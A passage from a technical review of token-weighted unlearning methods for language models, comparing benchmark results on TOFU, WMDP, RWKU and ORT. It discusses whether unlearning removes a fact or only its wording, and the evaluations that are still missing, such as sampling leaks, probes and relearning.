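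Another WMDP experiment compares the masks more fairly because Koh and colleagues chose settings that gave every method about 35% accuracy on MMLU. On StableLM Zephyr 3B, the entity mask and ETW both lowered biology accuracy to 36.5%, compared with 37.3% for NPO and 39.8% for unweighted ascent. The entity mask also had the lowest cybersecurity accuracy, although it had been the worst method on TOFU with the 1B model. Names of organisms, tools and substances may make up much of the content in technical passages, whereas the name in a TOFU answer is often just the author's, repeated.

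### Which one limits unlearning

Wu and Zhou treat the choice of tokens as the main problem, as do Koh and colleagues. Yüce and colleagues argue that even perfect labels achieve little with a poor loss, and that the score and the loss have to work together.

The evidence for plain ascent suggests that changing the loss matters more than choosing the tokens. In experiments by Yüce and colleagues, ascent reached a UQ of 39.5 with perfect labels, 39.4 with entropy weights and 39.7 with a mask from n-gram models, although entropy and the n-gram mask are much less accurate than the labels. More accurate selection would therefore probably not help ascent much. The NPO runs of Puning Yang and colleagues also show that changing the loss can matter far more than using hand labels, at least for exact recitation.

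With the saturated loss, the choice of tokens becomes important. UQ rose from 41.5 without token scores to 58.5 with ATWU's learned scores and 86.2 with labels. In this comparison, the better loss makes labels more useful because the developer can push hard on the selected tokens without continuing to push after their probabilities have collapsed.

It is less clear how far this extends, because the labelled runs cover only one small model and one split. Elsewhere, the effect of saturation alone varied widely. It raised UQ by about 40 points on the 8B model but had no effect on the 1B model's smallest split. A method can also score well without choosing tokens. RMU, which pushes the model's hidden vectors towards a random direction instead of lowering token probabilities, reached 85.9 on the 8B model.

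A stronger test would repeat the four runs with several random seeds and the same tuning budget for each, including a separate search for the forget weight. It would also need a random mask that selects as many tokens as the labels do. Comparing that mask with the labels under the saturated loss would show whether the gain comes from training on fewer tokens or from training on the right ones.

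## Whether reweighting suppresses the fact or only its wording

A model that no longer repeats a forget text may have lost its phrasing, the answer word in that context, or the fact itself, however someone asks for it or states it. Removing private information requires removing the fact. But token weights act on the tokens of one written answer, so they could suppress the phrasing or the answer word and leave the fact in place.

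A few extra questions distinguish these cases. In the running example, the answer to forget is "Bahraini author Aysha Al-Hashim predominantly wrote in the genre of Love Inspired." Love Inspired is a line of Christian romance novels, so "Christian romance" is a near-synonym. The table shows what to expect from a model that has lost only the phrasing, only the answer word in this context, or the whole fact.

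| Test | Phrasing lost | Answer word lost | Fact lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact recitation of the answer | fails | fails | fails |
| Original question, with "Christian romance" also accepted | succeeds | may succeed | fails |
| Reworded: "What kind of books is Aysha Al-Hashim known for?" | succeeds | may succeed | fails |
| Reversed: "Which Bahraini author writes Love Inspired novels?" | succeeds | probably succeeds | fails |
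| Multiple choice among four genres | succeeds | probably succeeds | chance level |

A model fine-tuned only on the forward question may never have been able to answer the reversed one, so a failure on the reversed question counts only if the model answered it correctly before unlearning. Extraction strength corresponds to the first row, where all three models fail, so it can't distinguish them.

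### What a token weight can reach

Moving weight from "predominantly" to "Love Inspired" shifts the update from the phrasing to the answer. With the invented confidences used earlier, the genre accounts for 30% of the first gradient-ascent update without a mask, and all of it with a mask that keeps only the fact tokens. A model trained with that mask should stop writing "Love Inspired" after "in the genre of", but it may still produce the rest of the sentence.

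Reweighting alone does not target the fact in other wordings, because each weighted forget loss is a sum of terms $w_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$, where both the token $x_t$ and its context $x_{<t}$ come from the forget text. No choice of weights adds a term for "Christian" at that position, for the letter of a multiple-choice option, or for "Aysha" as the answer to a question about Love Inspired. A fact mask even gives zero weight to the author's name, which is the answer to the reversed question, because the name only repeats the question in the forget text.

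Any effect on the other tests has to come through parameters that the predictions share. Ren and Sutherland derived a formula for this indirect effect in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (2024), which Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, apply to unlearning. For one small training step with learning rate $\eta$,

$$\Delta \log p(\text{test}) \approx -\eta\, A(\text{test})\, K(\text{test}, \text{forget})\, G(\text{forget}).$$

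$G$ is the gradient of the forget loss with respect to the logits, which for gradient ascent is $e_y - q$ at each position. $K$ contains the dot products between the parameter gradients of the two texts' logits, so it measures how much a change in one text's predictions changes the other's. $A$ accounts for the softmax in the test text.

Token weights multiply entries of $G$, so they change how much each position of the forget text contributes to the update. How much the update affects a differently worded question depends on $K$. The reworded question in the table has the same answer word and the same author, so its gradients may well resemble those at "Love" in the forget text. The answer to a multiple-choice item is a letter, so there is less reason to expect its gradients to overlap much with those at "Love".

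### The same fact in other formats

*LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (Ye, Zhang and Wu, 2025) measures how far forgetting carries over between formats. Its benchmark, ORT, covers 200 famous people with direct questions, fill-in-the-blank sentences, multiple-choice items, and questions that the model must answer one character at a time. The multiple-choice items use the same facts as the fill-in-the-blank sentences, and the character-by-character questions use the same facts as the direct questions, so only the format differs within each pair. The score is the probability of the correct answer.

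They ran gradient ascent on ordinary text about each person. They also tested direct preference optimisation (DPO), which here trains the model on question-answer pairs to prefer a refusal to its original answer. The table gives the percentage drop in the probability of the correct answer on Llama 3 8B, first for the people to be forgotten and then for knowledge the model should keep. The last column shows their own method.

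| Format | Gradient ascent | DPO | ROCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 42.5 / 8.4 | 48.9 / 33.0 | 71.5 / 3.5 |
| Fill in the blank | 49.0 / 21.0 | 27.3 / 20.4 | 59.6 / 7.8 |
| Multiple choice | 20.0 / 8.4 | 4.5 / 1.2 | 24.5 / 3.1 |
| Spelled answer | 14.6 / 4.2 | 11.6 / 6.1 | 28.7 / 1.8 |

Ye and colleagues distinguish two failures. In cross-task transfer failure, forgetting weakens as the test format becomes less like the training format. DPO shows this clearly, as it was trained on questions and had almost no effect on multiple choice. In unseen-token generalisation failure, forgetting weakens when the correct answer uses tokens that training never suppressed. Gradient ascent worked about equally well on questions and fill-in-the-blank items, where the answer is an ordinary word, and much worse when the answer was a letter or a string of characters.

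The multiple-choice figures make the failure look somewhat larger than it is. Gradient ascent lowered the probability of the correct option from 71.5% to 57.2%, a drop of 20%. But random guessing would still give 25% if the items have four options, and measured as a share of the probability above 25%, the drop is 31%. A multiple-choice item also shows the correct answer, so the model only has to select it, not generate it.

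The spelled answers are better evidence because the prompt doesn't reveal the answer. Before unlearning, Llama assigned them almost the same probability as ordinary answers (42.5% and 46.1%), so it could already produce answers in spelled form. Gradient ascent then reduced the probability of ordinary answers by 42.5% but that of spelled answers by only 14.6%. On a Mistral 7B model, it reduced the probability of spelled answers by 54.8%, but it also reduced the probability of spelled answers about retained knowledge by 41.5%, so most of the drop was general damage.

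None of these methods weights tokens. A fact mask would concentrate the update on the answer words whose suppression failed to carry over, so there is little reason to expect it to solve the problem. Wu and Zhou's multiple-choice test of hazardous biology is a partial check. In that test, selecting tokens barely changed Llama 2's accuracy after gradient ascent. Their graded weights did no better, with 43.3% accuracy compared with 42.2% for ascent on all tokens. Selection did lower accuracy on the cybersecurity questions, from 27.4% to 23.2%, but both values are close to the 25% expected from guessing.

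Ye and colleagues conclude that unlearning should act on the subject of the question, which stays the same in every format. Their method, rank-one concept redirection (ROCR), changes one weight matrix so that the model's internal vector for the person to be forgotten moves to that of someone else. The model then answers questions about Stephen King with facts about Donald Trump. ROCR gave the largest drops in every row of the table, with little damage elsewhere, but the correct multiple-choice option still kept about three quarters of its probability. The method removes everything about a person at once, which suits some deletion requests, but the new answers are false.

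### Where the suppressed probability goes

The probabilities at a position add up to 1, so other tokens gain whatever probability the answer word loses. Gradient ascent raises their logits in proportion to their current probabilities, which favours whichever of them is already most probable.

Suppose the model assigns probabilities of 0.90 to "Love", 0.06 to "inspirational" and 0.04 to "historical" after "in the genre of", and gradient ascent updates these three logits directly. When "Love" has fallen to 0.01, "inspirational" has risen to about 0.91 and "historical" to about 0.08. If those two had shared the lost probability in proportion to their starting values, they would have ended at 0.59 and 0.40. Ren and Sutherland call this concentration the squeezing effect. They described it in preference training, where lowering the probability of an already unlikely response moves probability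 to the most likely response.

The fact survives if the runner-up, the model's second most likely token, keeps the sentence's meaning. The runner-up to a wording token such as "predominantly" is probably a synonym, so the meaning stays the same. The runner-up to a fact token may also be a synonym, as here, but it may be a different genre, in which case the model assigns high probability to a false statement.

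A token weight does not change this outcome in the three-token example. The weight multiplies the changes to all three logits by the same number, so it changes how fast probability leaves "Love" but not where that probability goes. Saturation weighting does have the advantage of nearly stopping the update once the probability of "Love" has collapsed, while plain ascent continues until the runner-up has practically all the probability.

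Li and colleagues looked for the squeezing effect in unlearning, using a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion parameters and TOFU's 10% split. One forget answer said that Hsiao Yun-Hwa typically writes her books in English to reach a global audience. After NPO, the model answered, "She mainly writes in English." Word overlap with the original dropped from 1.00 to 0.20 and the probability score from 0.98 to 0.06, although the reply still contained the fact. The example is weaker evidence of retained knowledge than it seems, because English is a likely answer even from a model with no training data about the author.

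In a broader measurement that does not depend on that guess, they sampled many responses from the original model, grouped them by probability, and had a second language model judge how similar each was in meaning to the forget answer. The most probable fifth were the most similar. Gradient ascent and NPO both made this group more probable at first. The increase lasted under NPO, but under gradient ascent it was followed by general collapse, with output such as "always" repeated endlessly. NPO's final answers were considerably closer in meaning to the originals than were the answers of a model retrained without the forget set.

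Two remedies from the same paper add the model's own likely outputs to the forget loss. The token version, BS-T, replaces the one-hot target $e_y$ with a mixture,

$$t = (1-\lambda)\,e_y + \lambda\, q_{\text{top}},$$

where $q_{\text{top}}$ is the model's current prediction restricted to its $k$ most probable tokens and rescaled to sum to 1, and $\lambda$ sets how much of the loss falls on them. The logit gradient is then $t - q$. If the top $k$ tokens already hold nearly all the probability, $q_{\text{top}}$ is almost equal to $q$, and the gradient becomes $(1-\lambda)(e_y - q)$. This is gradient ascent with a smaller step, so the alternatives still gain. They lose only if $\lambda$ exceeds the total probability of the top $k$ tokens, or if a temperature flattens $q_{\text{top}}$ first, an option that Li and colleagues mention. In their plots the likely alternatives did fall throughout BS-T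 training, so either such a setting or the shared parameters must have contributed.

The sequence version, BS-S, is more direct because it samples whole answers that the model is confident in and adds them to the forget set. In the running example, a sampled answer such as "She mainly writes Christian romance" would become a separate forget text, so its tokens would get loss terms that reweighting the original sentence could not supply. On the 10% split with the 1B model, BS-S had a memorisation score of 0.59, compared with 0.58 for NPO (higher means better forgetting). The gain in retained ability was larger, at 0.63 compared with 0.58. Most parts of the memorisation score depend on the original wording or a close paraphrase, so the judge's ratings, which also favoured BS-S, are better evidence for it.

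### Flattening the alternatives

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters*, combine a narrow mask with a loss that acts on the alternatives too. Their method, PALU, starts from spans that a language model has labelled as sensitive and trains only on the first three tokens of each span. The reasoning is that a model which can't begin the fact won't continue it. At those positions it minimises

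$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i \in V_K}(z_i - c)^2,$$

where $V_K$ is the set of the $K$ tokens that a frozen copy of the model ranked highest, $z_i$ is the current logit of token $i$, and $c$ is a common target value. A separate term keeps predictions outside the sensitive spans close to the original ones.

The gradient on each logit is $2(z_i - c)/K$, which has no factor of $1-p$, so it stays large even when the model is nearly certain of the fact. The loss also lowers the logits of "inspirational" and "Christian" if they are above $c$, so the model can't simply switch to one of these synonyms at that position. But it has no term for a reversed question or a multiple-choice option letter.

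Zhai and colleagues set $K$ to 5,000, about a sixth of Llama 2's vocabulary, because using the whole vocabulary barely improved forgetting. For $c$ they chose the average of all the model's current logits. If training reached that target exactly, the 5,000 best candidates would all have the average logit, and greedy decoding would pick a token from outside the set, one that the original model scored low. In practice training must stop well short of this, since they measured fluency close to the original model's.

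With $K = 1$, general performance fell almost to zero. The paper attributes this to probability moving to synonyms. But that would make the model forget less, not lose its knowledge of other authors, so the drop probably has another cause.

The PALU paper reports its main results on TOFU's 5% split. On Llama 2 7B, forget quality was 0.71 for PALU and 0.63 for targeted preference optimisation, the method of Zhou and colleagues. The paper describes this difference as a relative improvement of 13%, but both scores are p-values far above the 0.05 threshold, and a higher p-value in that range does not mean that the model has forgotten more. The difference in model utility is more informative, because PALU's 0.624 is closer than the other method's 0.586 to the retrained model's 0.627.

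Another of their measurements suggests that PALU suppresses the original text too strongly. They tested whether a text's loss shows that it was in the forget set, using an AUC in which low values mean that forget texts are less probable than texts the model never saw. On Llama 3.1 8B, the AUC was 0.14 after PALU and 0.36 for the retrained model. PALU made forget texts so improbable that someone who reversed the test could tell which text was targeted for removal in 86% of pairs of forget and unseen texts, compared with 64% for the retrained model.

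### Extraction and paraphrase recovery

The results of Yüce and colleagues show how much suppressing the phrasing can differ from suppressing the fact in the same model. The table reports results for the 1B model on TOFU's 10% split. Lower is better for extraction strength and the worst-case paraphrase score, and higher is better for UQ, which subtracts retain damage from forgetting.

| Method | Extraction strength | Worst-case paraphrase score | UQ |
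|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.706 | 93.1 | 0 |
| DPO | 0.194 | 53.3 | 31.6 |
| GradDiff | 0.107 | 57.9 | 24.8 |
| FUNDIAL | 0.047 | about 55 | 35.4 |
| SatImp | 0.043 | 32.9 | 60.7 |
| ATWU | 0.035 | 14.5 | 78.1 |

GradDiff reduced extraction strength by 85% but the paraphrase score by only 38%. FUNDIAL, which applies a distillation loss to nouns, had a gap of 0.712 between its extraction strength on retained and forgotten answers, almost the same as ATWU's 0.717, but its UQ was less than half of ATWU's. Its paraphrase score in the table is calculated from the reported drop of 40.9%. FUNDIAL's loss lowers the probability of the printed noun but leaves the alternatives in their original proportions, which may be why the answer can still be recovered so easily under another wording.

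Extraction strength can barely distinguish these methods. A model that can supply only the last token of a 30-token answer scores 0.033, so FUNDIAL, SatImp and ATWU are all close to the minimum score. The tuning relied on extraction strength, so this limit also weakens the comparison.

ATWU's lead over SatImp on the paraphrase score is the best evidence that better token scores can help unlearning suppress more of the fact itself, not only its wording. Both methods use a saturated loss and score nearly the same on extraction. But they also differ in exponent and forget weight, so the lead may not come from the token scores alone.

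The paraphrase score is only a partial test of whether the fact is suppressed. Synonyms count as correct and the questions are reworded, but every prompt is still a forward question about the author. A retrained model was also not scored for comparison. Some TOFU questions have guessable answers, and the best of several attempts will sometimes be right by luck, so the remaining 14.5 points are not all leftover memory.

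TOFU may be an easy test of whether reweighting suppresses a fact or only its wording. Before unlearning, the 1B model answered reworded questions about retained authors correctly only 43% of the time on average, and the 8B model 68%. The smaller model had learned many of its facts from fine-tuning in only one wording, so suppressing that wording removes more of the fact than it would for a fact that appeared in hundreds of different training texts.

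### Robust forgetting without choosing tokens

RWKU avoids that weakness because it uses famous people the model already knew about, and because forgetting has to carry over from paragraphs to questions. The next table gives the percentage drop in the worst-case score on ten people to be forgotten and the percentage loss on knowledge to be kept.

| Method | Forgetting | Retain damage |
|---|---|---|
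| DPO | 12.3 | 17.0 |
| NPO | 47.6 | 39.1 |
| WGA | 78.0 | 26.1 |
| ATWU | 81.4 | 22.7 |
| GradDiff | 81.9 | 36.7 |
| JensUn | 85.4 | 36.1 |

GradDiff, which treats all tokens alike, caused as much forgetting as ATWU. Choosing tokens and saturating the loss reduced the damage to other knowledge by 14 points but did not make the forgetting more robust. A paragraph about a person states many facts in many contexts, and ascent on all of it may affect how the model represents the person, which would affect its answers to every question about them. General damage also explains some of GradDiff's result, but a uniform 37% loss would not by itself produce an 82% drop.

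Token scores improved forgetting under weaker losses. When Yüce and colleagues added ATWU's learned scores to DPO, NPO and SimNPO, forgetting rose by 7.3, 6.2 and 9.7 points respectively, and retain damage fell each time. The best result, 61.5 with SimNPO, was still well below plain GradDiff.

*LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets* (2025) reports that NPO and RMU still worked when the forget texts were rewritten, shortened or partly masked. The researchers infer that these methods depend more on a few meaningful cues than on the exact wording. That fits the idea that a mask can drop most of a sentence. However, a method that tolerates changes in its training text can still fail when a test uses a new format.

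RMU resists rewording without selecting any answer tokens. On TOFU's 10% split with the 8B model, it lowered the worst-case score from 99.5 to 12.8, while performance on retained authors fell by 1.3% and the model's general answers were as good as before. RMU's loss contains no target words; it scrambles the vectors at an early layer, which reworded questions also pass through.

JensUn went further on the same test, to 2.0, but its output became much less fluent, with the score for varied, non-repetitive text falling from 546 to 236. Its results also differed sharply between splits under the same loss settings. On the 5% split, the 1B model recovered none of the forgotten answers and hardly any of the retained ones, but on the 1% split, the 8B model still recovered 95% of what it should have forgotten.

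ATWU also had a worse worst-case score than DPO on the smallest split, which has 40 questions to forget. On the 1B model, DPO lowered the score to 17.5 and ATWU only to 52.5, or 7 and 21 recovered answers. ATWU did better on extraction strength, at 0.046 compared with 0.134 for DPO. On the 8B model, DPO's worst-case score was again lower, at 12.5 compared with 45.0, but its general answers got noticeably worse. ATWU's scorer had very few updates on this split, which probably explains part of the gap.

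DPO's success may not extend beyond questions. It trains the model to give a different reply to a question, and every prompt in the worst-case score is a question. Ye and colleagues found that DPO did well on that format but barely changed multiple-choice results.

### Tests that are still missing

Yüce and colleagues compute all their recovery scores with greedy decoding. A model that gives the correct answer a 5% chance never produces it under greedy decoding, but someone who samples 50 replies has a 92% chance of seeing it at least once. *Leak@k* (2025) reports that unlearned models leak forgotten information under this kind of sampling. Models trained with losses that fade as a token's probability falls could be especially prone to such leaks, because these losses leave a small probability on the answer by design.

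A word can also disappear from the output while the layers below still encode it. To address leakage from hidden states, *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) separates the final layer, which turns hidden vectors into word scores, from the rest of the network. Part of a gradient-ascent update goes to the suppressed word's row in that final layer. Changing that row alone could stop the model from writing "Love Inspired" without altering anything it computes about Aysha Al-Hashim. A probe, a small classifier trained on the hidden vectors, could detect whether they still encode the fact.

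Relearning is a harsher test, in which the experimenter briefly trains the unlearned model on related text that does not state the forgotten fact, then checks whether the fact returns. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) describes a simplified case with the names Anthony and Mark, which the model had learned as a pair. Unlearning raised the loss on both names, and how well relearning restored the pair depended on how strongly the relearning text correlated with it. The worst-case paraphrase score includes only a mild version of this test, since it puts retained question-answer pairs in the prompt without updating the model's weights.

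Relearning and probing tests of token-weighted models are hard to find. Wu and Zhou say they ran none, and warn that an update confined to a few tokens may leave traces that such attacks could exploit. The risk seems greatest for masks that cover only the beginning of a fact. If training suppresses "Love" but does not target the step from "Love" to "Inspired", any later training that makes "Love" likely again would bring back the whole answer.
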